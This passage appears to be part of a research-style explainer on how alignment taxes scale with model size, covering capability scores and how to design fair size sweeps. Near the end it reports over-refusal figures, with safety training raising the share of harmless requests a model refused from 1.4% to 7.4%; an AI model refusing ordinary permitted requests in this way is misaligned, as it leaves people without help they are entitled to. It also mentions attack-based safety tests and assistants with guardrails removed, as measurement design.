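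Reasoning at run time adds capability that the parameter count doesn't reflect. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, although o1 was about 30 times slower.

We therefore can't assume that a size threshold from an old sweep applies to new models. If Anthropic's switch from tax to bonus at about 10B parameters depended on capability, it would probably happen at a much smaller size today. This may be one reason newer small assistants didn't show the old tax when they had a single attempt at each task.

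Researchers could compare models by a capability score instead of parameter count. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes one that combines many benchmarks. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason before answering. In studies of how alignment taxes change with capability, the score should come from the model before alignment training, because a tax would otherwise lower the score too.

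Size still matters, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the undisclosed parameter counts of commercial models from how many facts they know, which would be impossible if factual knowledge no longer depended on size. The best axis for extrapolation may therefore depend on which ability alignment training puts at risk. Canale recommends reporting results against parameters, training compute and a capability score.

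### Designing a usable size sweep

A sweep across model sizes should apply one recipe to base models from a single family, with at least five sizes over a hundredfold range. Comparing finished assistants is a poor substitute. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that safety improved with size in the Gemma family but declined in the Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss families, and cautions that the families' safety data and training methods aren't comparable. It also found large differences in safety between two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B that share a base model, so size can't explain them.

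Pythia is well suited to studying the effect of model size because its 16 models, from 70M to 12B parameters, were trained on the same text in the same order. Qwen2.5 reaches 72B, but its sizes differ in architecture and pretraining settings. Kumar and colleagues started instead from released assistants whose safety guardrails had been removed. This isolates the effect of safety training but leaves out any performance lost in turning the base model into an assistant.

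Using one recipe for every model size need not mean using identical settings. Canale used the same learning rate at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, which may partly explain why the smallest model lost capability during correction. Giving every size the same data and trying the same number of settings for each would be fairer to small models.

The sweep should then train each model to the same level of safety, while limiting both over-refusal and capability loss. Both limits are needed because safety training can increase over-refusal even when it barely changes capability. In *EOPSA* (2026), safety training raised Qwen3-32B's average safety score from 74.0% to 99.7% and changed its average reasoning score by only 0.34 points. However, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 1.4% to 7.4%.

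Some models will not reach the target within these limits. Researchers should report that these models need more training than the largest amount tried. If most of them are small, leaving them out makes small models seem to need less training to align than they do, and exaggerates how steeply the required training rises with model size.

The safety test can bias the result in the other direction. A fixed attacker may find a smaller share of the failures in stronger models, which makes the alignment tax on large models look lower than it is. Canale suggests repeating the measurement with an attacker that grows with the model and attributing the difference between the two exponents to the attacker. The attacks used in training should also differ from those used in the test, so that models don't score well just because they trained on the same attacks.

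Researchers can test a trend by fitting it to all but the largest model and checking whether it predicts that model's result. Canale's Pythia fit passed this test, though the test covered only one step up in size. The largest model needs several runs too, even though it is the most expensive to repeat, because a single unusual run could make a sound trend appear to fail.
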